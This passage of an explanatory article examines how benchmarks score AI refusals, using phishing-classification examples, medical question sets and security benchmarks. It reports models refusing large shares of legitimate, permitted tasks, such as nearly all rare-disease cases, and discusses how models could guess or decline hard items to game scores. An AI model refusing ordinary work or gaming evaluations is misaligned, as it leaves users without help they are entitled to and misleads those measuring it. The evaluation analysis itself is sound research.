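| Model A, fail-closed | 96.5% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 3.25% | 91.6% |
| Model B, no refusals | 95.6% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 3.00% | 89.1% |

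All four rows use the same replies from Model A. Model A beats Model B on both F1 and accuracy if the evaluator excludes refusals or fails closed, and loses on both if the evaluator fails open or counts refusals as wrong.

The ranking also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of 10,000 messages are phishing, and the refusal and error rates within each class stay the same, the F1 scores are much lower and their order changes.

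| | F1 at 20% phishing | F1 at 1% phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, refusals excluded | 91.9% | 41.0% |
| Model A, refusals wrong | 76.8% | 28.6% |
| Model A, fail-open | 79.0% | 38.3% |
| Model A, fail-closed | 91.6% | 36.9% |
| Model B, no refusals | 89.1% | 37.0% |

Failing closed is slightly worse than failing open here, though it was far better on the test set. It stops 25 more phishing messages but also about 124 more harmless ones. Model A with fail-open scoring now beats Model B, which it previously trailed by ten points.

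Medical researchers face the same choice when a scan is unreadable or a test result is missing. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) found that most studies exclude such results or handle them with simple rules. Counting them all as positive corresponds to failing closed, and counting them all as negative corresponds to failing open. Medical researchers call counting them as wrong "intention to diagnose". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends it as a conservative choice that avoids overestimating a test's accuracy.

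A conservative estimate can still be inaccurate. Stahlmann and colleagues cite work in which intention to diagnose, counting every missing result as positive, and counting every missing result as negative all gave substantially biased estimates.

A study can also report results under more than one scoring rule. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* tested ChatGPT on 155 malignant and 145 benign masses. Its main analysis counts inconclusive replies as misclassifications, and a second analysis excludes them.

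### The formula behind the scores

A short formula explains the differences in recall. Suppose a test set has M malicious items and the model refuses a share r of them. It answers (1 − r) × M items and catches a share R of those, where R is its answered-only recall. The scoring rule then counts a share c of the refused items as caught, which adds r × M × c. Adding the two and dividing by M gives:

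full-set recall = (1 − r) × R + r × c

For Model A, r is 0.25 and R is 0.94, so full-set recall is 0.705 + 0.25c. Recall is 70.5% with no credit for refusals and 95.5% with full credit.

The false positive rate has the same form. Let q be the refusal rate on benign items, F the answered-only false positive rate, and d the share of refused benign items that the rule counts as false alarms:

full-set false positive rate = (1 − q) × F + q × d

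Model A refuses 1.25% of benign messages, so its false positive rate is 0.02 + 0.0125d. The three full-set rules differ only in the values they assign to c and d.

| Rule | Refused malicious items counted as caught (c) | Refused benign items counted as false alarms (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Fail-open | 0 | 0 |
| Fail-closed | 1 | 1 |

The gap in recall between failing open and failing closed is always r, the share of malicious items the model refuses, however good the model is. If a model refuses 2% of malicious items, switching between them changes its recall by only two points.

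Excluding refusals is the same as setting c equal to R, since the formula then reduces to R. Using answered-only recall therefore means assuming that Model A would have caught 94% of the phishing messages it refused. That is a strong assumption if those messages were unusually hard or easy.

Excluding refusals also changes the mix of phishing and benign messages, which affects precision and F1. If Model A had labelled every message, with the same error rates as on the ones it answered, it would have caught 188 phishing messages and flagged about 16 benign ones. Its F1 would then be 93.0%, compared with 91.9% in the table.

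The credit c can also be a fraction. If Model B is the fallback and catches 90% of the phishing that Model A refuses, c is 0.9. Recall is then 93.0%, which is higher than Model B's own 90.0% but measures the two models together rather than Model A alone.

When refusals earn no credit, full-set accuracy is answered-only accuracy multiplied by coverage, the share of items that received a label. Model A has 94% coverage and 97.3% answered-only accuracy, so its full-set accuracy is 91.5%. Readers can use this formula to convert a published score from one form to the other if the evaluator reports the number of refusals.

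### Refusal as a third outcome

An evaluator can also count refusals as a separate outcome. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this for indeterminate test results, and recommends counting positive, indeterminate and negative results separately for each true class. The table of Model A's counts at the start of this section has that form.

Model A caught 70.5% of the phishing messages, missed 4.5% and refused 25%. It passed 96.75% of the benign messages, flagged 2% and refused 1.25%. These figures assume nothing about the refused messages, and together with the class totals they are enough to calculate the other scores. But they don't rank the models. Model B both missed more phishing than Model A (10% against 4.5%) and caught more (90% against 70.5%).

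Even when refusals are recorded as a third outcome, scoring software can apply a hidden rule to them. Suppose the evaluator records "refused" as the model's label and computes F1 for the phishing class. The 50 refused phishing messages count against recall, but the 10 refused benign ones aren't false positives, because their recorded label isn't "phishing". F1 is therefore 79.0%, the same as failing open, while accuracy is 91.5%, the same as counting refusals as wrong.

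Macro-averaging can cause a bigger error. Model A's F1 is 79.0% for phishing and 97.8% for benign, an average of 88.4%. No message has the true label "refused", so the F1 for that label is zero. If the software includes that zero in the average, the macro-averaged F1 falls to 58.9%.

### Worst-case bounds

These counts don't show how Model A would have done if it had labelled every message. The economist Charles Manski deals with missing data by calculating the score under the worst and best possible values and reporting both. Model A's recall would have been 70.5% if it had missed all 50 refused phishing messages and 95.5% if it had caught them all.

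| Metric | Model A, lowest possible | Model A, highest possible | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 97.5% | 95.6% |
| Precision | 84.4% | 92.3% | 88.2% |
| Recall | 70.5% | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| False positive rate | 2.00% | 3.25% | 3.00% |
| F1 | 76.8% | 93.9% | 89.1% |

Model B's score lies inside Model A's range on every metric, so we can't tell from this test which model would be better if both had to label every message. For recall, the answer depends on the 50 phishing messages Model A refused. Model A would match Model B if it caught 39 of them, or 78%. It caught 94% of the phishing messages it answered, so it would fall short only if the refused ones were considerably harder.

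The best possible F1, 93.9%, is higher than any in the table of scoring rules. It requires Model A to be right about every refused message in both classes, whereas failing open and failing closed each count it as right about the refused messages in only one class.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces these bounds to work Manski published in 1989. The bounds require no assumption about the missing data, so a bad assumption about it can't make them wrong. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, whereas strong assumptions invite dispute. Two evaluators who disagree about why Model A refuses should still agree that its recall on this test set is between 70.5% and 95.5%.

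Each range is as wide as the refusal rate for that class, so Model A's refusals leave 25 points of uncertainty about recall but only 1.25 about the false positive rate. People usually object that such bounds are too wide to be useful, which fits the range for recall but not the one for the false positive rate. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used the idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but gave it up because the results were often very conservative.

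Knowing why answers are missing can sometimes narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where the records give different reasons for missing test results. In a phishing test, suppose 20 of the 50 refusals came from an account suspension that affected a random part of a shuffled test set. Those 20 messages should resemble the others, so the evaluator can set them aside and calculate the bounds from the remaining 180. Recall would then be between 141/180 and 171/180, or 78.3% and 95.0%.

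An evaluator can also make the modest assumption that Model A would have caught at least half of the phishing messages it refused to classify, which puts its recall at 83% or higher.

These ranges describe only the effect of refusals on this set of messages. A different sample of 200 phishing messages would give somewhat different counts, which adds further uncertainty.

### Benchmarks that score refusals as failures

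*GlobeBench*, the test of simulating environments in text, shows how much the scoring rule can matter with real models. It has 1,632 items on subjects such as coding and games. It scores a refusal as a failure because a simulator that returns nothing is useless in a longer simulation. It also reports what the four Claude models that refused would have scored without the items they refused.

| Model | Refused | Published score | Answered-only score | Worst-case bounds |
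|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 26.4% | 44.9% | 26.4% to 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 21.6% | 36.6% | 21.6% to 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 15.9% | 44.2% | 15.9% to 79.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 7.3% | 36.8% | 7.3% to 87.5% |

Opus 5.5 ranks first under both scores, but when refusals are left out, Fable 5.1 drops from second to last and Opus 5 moves from third to a close second. The worst-case bounds, calculated here from the published counts, are so wide that almost any order is possible.

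The order of the last two models also depends on how attempts that fail for reasons other than refusal are scored. The answered-only scores exclude refusals but count 90 other attempts with no usable answer as failures. Fable 5.1 accounts for 82 of these, mostly because it reached its output limit before answering. Excluding them too would raise its score to 40.0%, ahead of Fable 5.

Among all 20 models, Fable 5 ranks 18th by published score but would rank fourth by answered-only score, behind GPT-6 Astra and the two Opus models in the table. *GlobeBench* warns against this comparison because each model that refuses would be scored on a different selection of items.

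Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 items on coding but only 11 of the 334 on games. The models as a group did better on games than on coding, so Fable 5.1's answered-only score gives extra weight to an easier subject.

It is fairer to compare models on a subject with few refusals, such as games. Fable 5.1 scored 50.6% on games with refusals counted as failures and would score 52.3% with them excluded, so the scoring rule makes little difference there. Its published score on games ranked second, behind GPT-6 Astra's 53.0%, but it ranked tenth overall. This suggests that refusals account for much of its low overall rank, though it may also be unusually good at games.

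In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) objects to scoring refusals as failures. The benchmark hides logic puzzles in invented documents, such as letters and receipts, and tests whether models can find and solve them. Content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and another attempt failed in transmission, which left 14 answers.

Fable 5.1's F1 for recovering the facts of the puzzles was 0.023 across all 600 attempts, the lowest of the 25 models. On the 14 it answered, its scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, while the best model overall, GPT-6 Sol, scored 0.966. Fable 5.1 could therefore rank last or close to first, depending on whether unanswered attempts are counted, although 14 puzzles are far too few to establish the higher rank.

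Eisner argues that a benchmark that counts refusals as failures partly measures the providers' filters. He treats the affected scores as lower bounds and prints each model's coverage beside them. This is better than reporting the score alone, but his main table still ranks the models by F1 across all attempts, so a reader who looks only at the ranking will see Fable 5.1 at the bottom.

The same table shows why the cause of a missing answer matters. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 have almost identical scores, 0.628 and 0.625, but Kimi K3 lost 157 attempts to transmission errors, whereas filters blocked 206 of Fable 5's. If missing answers scored zero, as the figures for Fable 5.1 imply, dividing each score by coverage gives the F1 on answered attempts alone, which is about 0.85 for Kimi K3 and 0.95 for Fable 5.

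A model can also refuse every item in one part of a benchmark. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but answered many of those written as prose. Its score on the formal puzzles is zero if refusals count as failures and undefined if they are excluded.

### Raw and answered-only scores side by side

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of score in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They compared Fable 5 with GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models on eight sets of medical questions. The raw score counts refusals as wrong. The other three models refused almost none of the questions in the three sets below.

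| Question set | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5, raw | Fable 5, answered-only | Other three models, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA Text | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5% to 54.6% |

On MedQA and PubMedQA, Fable 5 moves from last to first when refusals are left out. On MedXpertQA Text it is first either way. That result is the most secure, because Fable 5 would still have come first even if it had answered every refused question incorrectly.

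Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5's problem is its refusals, not its ability. The MedQA results are good evidence for this. Fable 5 got no credit for 258 questions, of which it refused 222 and answered 36 wrongly. The other three models all answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly. At most 36 of the 215 are questions Fable 5 answered wrongly, so at least 179 are questions it refused. Most of the refused questions were therefore easy for the other models, so Fable 5 probably didn't score well only by avoiding hard questions.

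The evidence that Fable 5 is better than GPT-5 on MedQA is much weaker. Fable 5 leads by 0.6 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. Fable 5's score also covers only the 1,051 questions it answered, while GPT-5's covers all 1,273. Rescoring GPT-5 on the same 1,051 questions would make the comparison fairer.

Answered-only scores are almost meaningless when a model refuses nearly every case. In RareBench, a model has to list ten possible diagnoses for a patient with a rare disease. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, or 99.4%. One more reply was unreadable, so only six replies could be scored.

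Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable 5 ranked the correct disease first in 0.36% of cases, which matches four correct answers out of all 1,122 cases. They describe the figure as based on the six answers, but it can't be, because one correct answer in six would already be 17%. With six as the denominator, four correct answers would score 67%, more than twice the score of any other model.

Neither number is a useful estimate of Fable 5's diagnostic ability. A 95% confidence interval for four out of six runs from about 30% to 90%, and it doesn't account for which cases Fable 5 answered. When Okonkwo and colleagues tried a more neutral prompt on the refused cases, Fable 5 answered 104 of them and ranked the correct disease first in 39.4%. They caution that these 104 cases aren't a representative sample either.

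### Security benchmarks that drop unreadable replies

Security benchmarks often give too little information to convert one kind of score into the other. Hasan and BusiReddyGari, for example, don't report how many unreadable replies they dropped, some of which could have been refusals.

We can partly answer this from their other figures for the balanced test, which had 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate addresses. When a model answers only 0 or 1, its AUC is the average of its accuracies on the two classes. Its overall accuracy equals that average only if the answered items are evenly split between the classes or the model is equally accurate on both.

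Accuracy and AUC agree to four decimal places in all six of their balanced results. For Grok 3 without examples, both are 0.8914, even though its accuracy was about 97% on one class and 81% on the other. If the exclusions had removed even 20 more addresses from one class than from the other, the two figures would have differed, so label-dependent refusal can have had very little effect on that result. This comparison can't detect refusals that fell equally on both classes.

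*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 609 multiple-choice questions about malware. Each question came with a report of what a malicious file did when it ran in isolation. A model had to select every correct option and no others, and overall accuracy ranged from about 23% to 34%.

Deason and colleagues' charts give the number of "parsable responses" for each model, which suggests that the accuracy figures leave out replies without a readable answer. Refusals have no separate category, so they would be left out along with badly formatted answers. When a large share of a model's replies couldn't be read, Deason and colleagues adjusted that model's prompt. This probably recovered many answers, but it meant that the models didn't all receive the same instructions.

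With scores this close, a modest number of missing answers could change the ranking. If the benchmark dropped missing answers, a model that answered 80% of the questions and got 34% of those right would rank above one that answered every question and got 30% right. If missing answers counted as failures, the first model's score would fall to 27% and it would rank below the second.

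## Which score answers which question

Whether a refusal should lower a model's score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A researcher may want to know how well the model could label phishing if it answered every request. Someone testing the provider's safeguards wants to know whether the model declines the right requests. A company choosing a mail filter needs to know how well the service would work in practice, refusals included.

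### How well the model could label

One argument for leaving refusals out is that a refusal isn't a label. It doesn't show whether the model would have been right or wrong, so it shouldn't count for or against the model's skill. Removing refused items from the denominator achieves that.

Model A caught 94% of the phishing messages it answered. Applying that figure to all phishing messages means assuming that the ones it refused were similar to the ones it answered, which is doubtful.

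The best test is to obtain the missing labels. An evaluator with a verified account could resend the 60 refused messages under relaxed safeguards. If that isn't possible, the worst-case range for recall, 70.5% to 95.5%, is a safer answer than 94%.

An estimate of skill is useful to researchers who track what models can do and to security teams deciding whether to apply for verified access. It is a poor guide for customers who will encounter the refusals.

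### Whether the model declines the right requests

Refusing a harmful request is correct, so a test of safeguards should reward it. Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) had to decide when this applies in *MemRiskBench*. Their benchmark runs AI agents through 120 scripted episodes to see whether information stored in memory leads them into harmful mistakes, such as using an outdated address or disclosing one user's data to another.

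By default, an agent that refuses to act fails the episode. But refusing is the safe outcome in two of the five risk categories, leaking data and breaking an earlier restriction. Jiang and colleagues therefore also publish a second score that counts refusals in those categories as passes. Readers who want a useful agent can use the default score, and those worried about leaks can use the second.

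Under the second version, an agent that refused everything would pass every episode in both categories. A test of safeguards therefore also needs legitimate requests, so that evaluators can report separate refusal rates for harmful and legitimate requests.

Every request in a phishing benchmark is legitimate, even when the email isn't, so the model shouldn't refuse any of them. Rewarding Model A for choosing to refuse 50 phishing messages would therefore reward a mistake. Fail-closed scoring still gives credit for those 50 messages because the filter stops them, whether or not the model was right to refuse.

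### What a refusal costs the customer

A customer needs a decision on every message, so refused messages belong in the denominator. If the customer has no other way to handle them, each refusal is a failure of the service, and counting it as wrong is a reasonable first measure.

This measure does not separate a model's refusal policy from its skill at labelling. Model A's full-set accuracy of 91.5% reflects 25 wrong labels and 60 refusals. A model that labelled every message and got 85 wrong would have the same accuracy. Most customers would be better off with Model A, because they can see a refusal and send the message elsewhere, but would not notice a wrong label.

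Assigning a cost to each outcome separates the two. Suppose a missed phishing message costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and having a person review a refused message costs 5, and that the reviewers are always right. Model A's 9 missed phishing messages and 16 false alarms cost 9 × 100 + 16 × 1 = 916. Reviewing its 60 refusals adds 300, for a total of 1,216.

The table gives the total for other ways of handling the refusals. The last column applies the same refusal and error rates to 10,000 messages, 1% of which are phishing.

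| | Test set: 1,000 messages, 20% phishing | 10,000 messages, 1% phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, a person reviews refusals | 1,216 | 1,392 |
| Model A, fail-open | 5,916 | 3,148 |
| Model A, fail-closed | 926 | 772 |
| Model A, with Model B as fallback | 1,416 | 902 |
| Model B alone | 2,024 | 1,297 |
| No model, stop every message | 800 | 9,900 |

On the test set, cost depends more on how refusals are handled than on which model is used. Model A costs less than half as much as Model B if it fails closed, and almost three times as much if it fails open.

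Model A with review stays cheaper than Model B until each review costs about 18.5, when Model A's total (916 + 60 × 18.5) reaches Model B's 2,024. This result doesn't require perfect reviewers. If they missed eight of the 50 refused phishing messages, Model A's total would rise by 800 and still be slightly lower than Model B's.

When phishing is rare, however, Model A with review costs more than Model B, because the company pays people to read a lot of harmless mail. A review would have to cost less than about 4.4 for Model A to be cheaper.

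The last row is a reason to treat these costs with caution. On the test set, the policy with the lowest cost is to stop every message without using a model. This would be absurd for a real company. It has the lowest cost here because the cost of a false alarm is so low and the test set contains so much phishing. If a false alarm cost 1.2 instead of 1, Model A with fail-closed handling would have a lower cost. Evaluators who report costs should include a trivial policy like this one as a check.

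### Chow's rule

Selective classification, the study of classifiers that can withhold an answer, explains why stopping every refused message costs less than having a perfect reviewer look at each one. Under the basic rule, which C. K. Chow worked out in 1970, a classifier should abstain when the expected cost of its best answer is higher than the cost of abstaining.

For a message with probability p of being phishing, the expected costs in the example are:

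let it through: 100 × p

stop it: 1 × (1 − p)

send it to a reviewer: 5

Review is worthwhile only if both other options cost more than 5. Stopping a message never costs more than 1, so review is never worthwhile under these costs.

If a false alarm cost 50, the rule would send a message to a reviewer whenever p was between 5% and 90%. Phishing makes up 83% of the messages Model A refused, so stopping one would cost an average of 50 × 1/6, or about 8.3. Reviewing it would cost only 5. Stopping and reviewing would cost the same if a false alarm cost 30.

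The rule is simpler when every error carries the same penalty. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for abstaining at c. The classifier should abstain if the probability of its most likely label is no higher than 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, for example, it should answer only when that probability is above 80%.

Companies often can't assign a loss to abstaining, particularly when losses come in different units, such as analysts' hours and stolen passwords. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare Chow's approach, which needs that number, with two that don't. One sets a maximum error rate for the answered items and answers as many as possible within it. The other sets a minimum coverage and minimizes the error rate. They proved that all three lead to the same kind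 of rule, which is to answer the items whose expected loss is below some threshold and withhold the rest.

Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. It proposes limiting how often the classifier may abstain, which requires neither exact probabilities nor known costs.

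Refusals follow Chow's rule only if the model refuses the messages it is least sure about. Model A's nine missed phishing messages account for 900 of its total cost of 1,216. The rule is meant to make a classifier abstain on messages like those nine, but Model A refused 60 others instead.

### Risk-coverage curves

Changing the threshold for abstaining changes both the coverage and the error rate on the items the model still answers (the selective risk). Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits this method to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and others.

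Suppose Model B, which made 44 errors on the 1,000 messages, also reported a confidence score for each label. These invented figures show what could happen if it withheld some of those labels.

| Labels withheld | Errors left | Coverage | Errors as a share of answered messages | Errors as a share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 100% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100 at random | about 40 | 90% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
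| The 100 least certain | 14 | 90% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| The 200 least certain | 6 | 80% | 0.75% | 0.6% |

Withholding the labels Model B is least certain about improves the error rate on answered messages, while withholding labels at random does not. This is because, in this example, the labels it is less certain about are more likely to be wrong.

Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) found that this gives too much weight to confident mistakes. For example, if the answer a model is most sure of is wrong, the curve starts at an error rate of 100%, however good the other answers are. The paper recommends using errors as a share of all items, as in the last column. This share measures the risk of an undetected mistake.

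Model A provides only one point on a curve of error rate against coverage, at 94% coverage and a 2.7% error rate on the answered messages. Its customers can't choose another point, because the provider decides what the model refuses. They also can't assume that more refusals would make the remaining labels more accurate.

### A phishing filter that holds back when unsure

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, built a phishing system that limits false alarms by withholding action on doubtful emails. A language model first gives each email a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then compares that score with the scores of 2,000 emails known to be legitimate:

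p-value = (1 + number of legitimate emails scoring at least as high) / 2,001

A low p-value means that very few legitimate emails look so suspicious. It is not the probability that the email is legitimate.

| p-value | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Deliver the email |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Send it to an analyst |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Send it to a specialist |
| 0.005 or below | Block it automatically, with the option to reverse the block |

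The thresholds limit the false positive rate. On average, no more than 1% of legitimate emails should have a p-value of 0.01 or below, if new legitimate mail resembles the 2,000 reference emails. There is no guarantee about how much phishing the system catches.

With Claude Sonnet 4 and a target of 1%, the method cut the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to use. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores across the whole collection, which left very few possible thresholds. Averaging three runs produced more distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

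These recall figures cover unwanted mail in general, because 71% of the "phishing" class was ordinary spam. The false positive rate can also exceed its limit when the mail changes. When the team calibrated BERT, an older and smaller language model, on legitimate emails from one source and tested it on those from another, the rate reached 2.1%, twice the target.

A refused email has no score, so a system like this needs a rule for refusals. One option is to give every refusal the highest possible score, in both the reference set and live mail. If a model refused legitimate emails at Model A's rate of 1.25%, about 25 of the 2,000 reference emails would be refusals. A newly refused email would have a p-value of 26/2,001, or 0.013, and would go to an analyst.

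This is better than choosing between fail-open and fail-closed in advance, because the action depends on the model's refusals of legitimate mail. But a provider can change its safety classifier at any time, and the company would then have to score the reference emails again.

### Should a benchmark reward a model for not answering?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks should stop penalising abstention. Their argument runs as follows:

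- A confident wrong answer usually does more harm than "I don't know".
- Most benchmarks give both of them zero points.
- A model that is unsure can therefore gain points by guessing and can't lose any.
- Developers choose and tune their models partly by these scores, so they end up with models that guess.

The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One set of prompts gave no scoring rule, and another told the models that errors carried no penalty.

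| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no scoring rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a stated scoring rule, o4-mini has the higher accuracy even though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, GPT-5-mini would be far ahead, with −4.8 points per 100 questions against −56.2 for o4-mini.

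Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt. Deducting L points for an error is equivalent to giving a credit of t = L/(1 + L) for abstaining. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a credit of 0.75, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

The scoring rule can also affect what developers have reason to do. In one test, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the answers differed. Under ordinary scoring, this precaution lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for errors, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

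The argument is convincing when a model abstains because it is uncertain, and it applies to phishing labels if the penalty is large enough. With two possible labels, the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so with a penalty of 1, abstaining would not improve a well-calibrated model's expected score.

The argument for crediting abstentions doesn't carry over to safety refusals, because its first premise compares abstaining with giving an answer that is probably wrong. Suppose a benchmark gave Model A 0.75 points for each of its 60 refusals. Its total would rise from 915 points to 960, above Model B's 956. But if Model A is as accurate on refused messages as on the others, it would have labelled about 57 of the 60 correctly, so the credit would reward it for avoiding errors it was unlikely to make.

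The SimpleQA results suggest a way to tell abstentions from policy refusals. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered by default but only 1.5% when told that wrong answers carried no penalty. An evaluator could add the same instruction to a phishing prompt. Abstentions should mostly disappear, but policy refusals would probably remain because the policy doesn't depend on the scoring rule.

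### Measuring whether refusals track errors

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Refusal Index, which measures how closely a model's refusals match its likely errors. "Refusal" here means abstention on factual questions. The index is the rank correlation between the probability that a model declines a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong. A value of 1 means that the questions the model is most likely to decline are exactly those it is most likely to get wrong, and 0 means no such relationship.

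Neither probability can be measured from a single reply, so the method runs the test twice. The model may decline questions in the first pass, and in the second a new prompt requires it to answer every question it declined. The questions then fall into four groups, according to whether the model first declined and whether its answer was right. Pan and colleagues assume that the tendency to decline and the tendency to be wrong both follow a bell-shaped distribution, and find the correlation between them that best explains the four counts.

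The results for four of the 16 models on SimpleQA show that declining often is different from declining well.

| | Questions declined | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 0.12 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite declined far more often than GPT-4.1 but seems to have been worse at choosing which questions to decline. Prompts that made models more cautious raised their refusal rates without changing the index much. It is therefore easier to change how often a model declines than how well it identifies the questions it would get wrong.

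The same method could test whether a model's safety refusals should earn the same credit as abstentions. Suppose an evaluator got Model A to label all 60 messages it had refused. If 30 of those labels (50%) were wrong, compared with 2.7% of the labels it gave without refusing, the refusals would be preventing many errors. If only two (3.3%) were wrong, the refusals would be preventing almost no errors and should not earn credit.

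Claude Fable 5's refusals on MedQA look more like the second case, since most of the questions it refused were easy for other models. But nobody forced Fable 5 to answer them, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

Pan and colleagues warn that the index may not extend to safety-based refusals. Also, a prompt that demands an answer may work on an unsure model, but it can't turn off a provider's safety classifier. For provider blocks, the second pass would need an account with relaxed safeguards, if the provider offers one for the same model.

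### Would penalising refusals weaken safeguards?

If a benchmark penalizes refusals, model developers have a reason to reduce them, and loosening the safeguards may be the quickest way. That would help attackers as well as customers who want fewer interruptions.

This objection assumes, like the argument about guessing, that developers shape their models to suit the scores. There is some evidence that rewards for not answering can change a model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But those rewards acted on the models directly, whereas a published benchmark has to influence the people who train them. Neither this study nor the work by Kalai and colleagues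 shows a provider changing a safety filter because of a score.

Leaving refusals out of the score can also mislead defenders. A security team might choose a model for its excellent answered-only recall and then discover during an attack that it refuses requests, as Hugging Face did when commercial services blocked its log analysis. Developers could also game answered-only scores by having a model decline difficult messages. A model that answered one message correctly and refused the rest would score 100%.

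For phishing labels, the case for showing refusals outweighs the objection, because a provider should be able to reduce these refusals without allowing anything dangerous. The objection is stronger for benchmarks that ask for working exploits, where the provider may have intended the model to refuse.

Testing the same model on harmful requests would show whether the provider had merely loosened its safeguards. Looser safeguards would reduce refusals on both phishing classification tasks and harmful requests, while a better classifier could reduce refusals on the phishing tasks without reducing them on harmful requests.

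This works only if people pay attention to both results. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few separate hallucination tests can outweigh the many prominent benchmarks that reward guessing, and a separate safety test could be ignored in the same way. Publishing the two refusal rates next to the accuracy figure would make the safety result harder to ignore.

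## What an evaluation should record and report

Model A beats Model B under some scoring rules and loses under others, so an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the results can determine which model wins, perhaps without meaning to. Evaluators can prevent this by recording the rule before sending the first request, along with every other setting that can change how many messages the model refuses.

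### Before the run

Evaluators should choose the scoring rule based on the question they want to answer. For example, a company whose mail filter lets unlabelled messages through should score refusals as fail-open. Evaluators can still publish other scores if readers know which one the plan named.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether language models that screen start-ups favour founders from elite universities. For the last of three studies, Facchini wrote an analysis plan before collecting the data and reported the results under both that plan and a different analysis. The preference was significant in 34 of 36 combinations of model and business pitch under the plan and in 33 under the alternative, so readers can see that the change of method made little difference.

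The plan should name the exact model version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the latest dated version of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` always refers to the same version. Even a precise name isn't always enough. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Facchini found this only in Google's changelog.

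The plan should also state whether fallback is on and which access tier the account has, since verified users may get fewer refusals. Fallback should be off in a test of a single model. Anthropic doesn't offer its automatic fallback for batch jobs, so a batch run can show refusals that a customer sending live requests wouldn't see.

### How far the prompt can move a result

The evaluator should fix and publish the full prompt, because its wording can matter more than the choice of model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) introduces PhishNChips, a benchmark of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. A language model wrote the text of the emails, and each phishing email contained a real malicious link. Eleven models judged every email under ten system prompts (standing instructions that set a model's role before it sees a message), for a total of 220,000 judgements.

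When the system prompt prioritized security, GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails but also blocked about 83% of the legitimate ones. When the prompt prioritized efficiency, the model let through 97% of the phishing emails. With a third prompt, which told it to check whether the sender's address and the links used the same domain, the model caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

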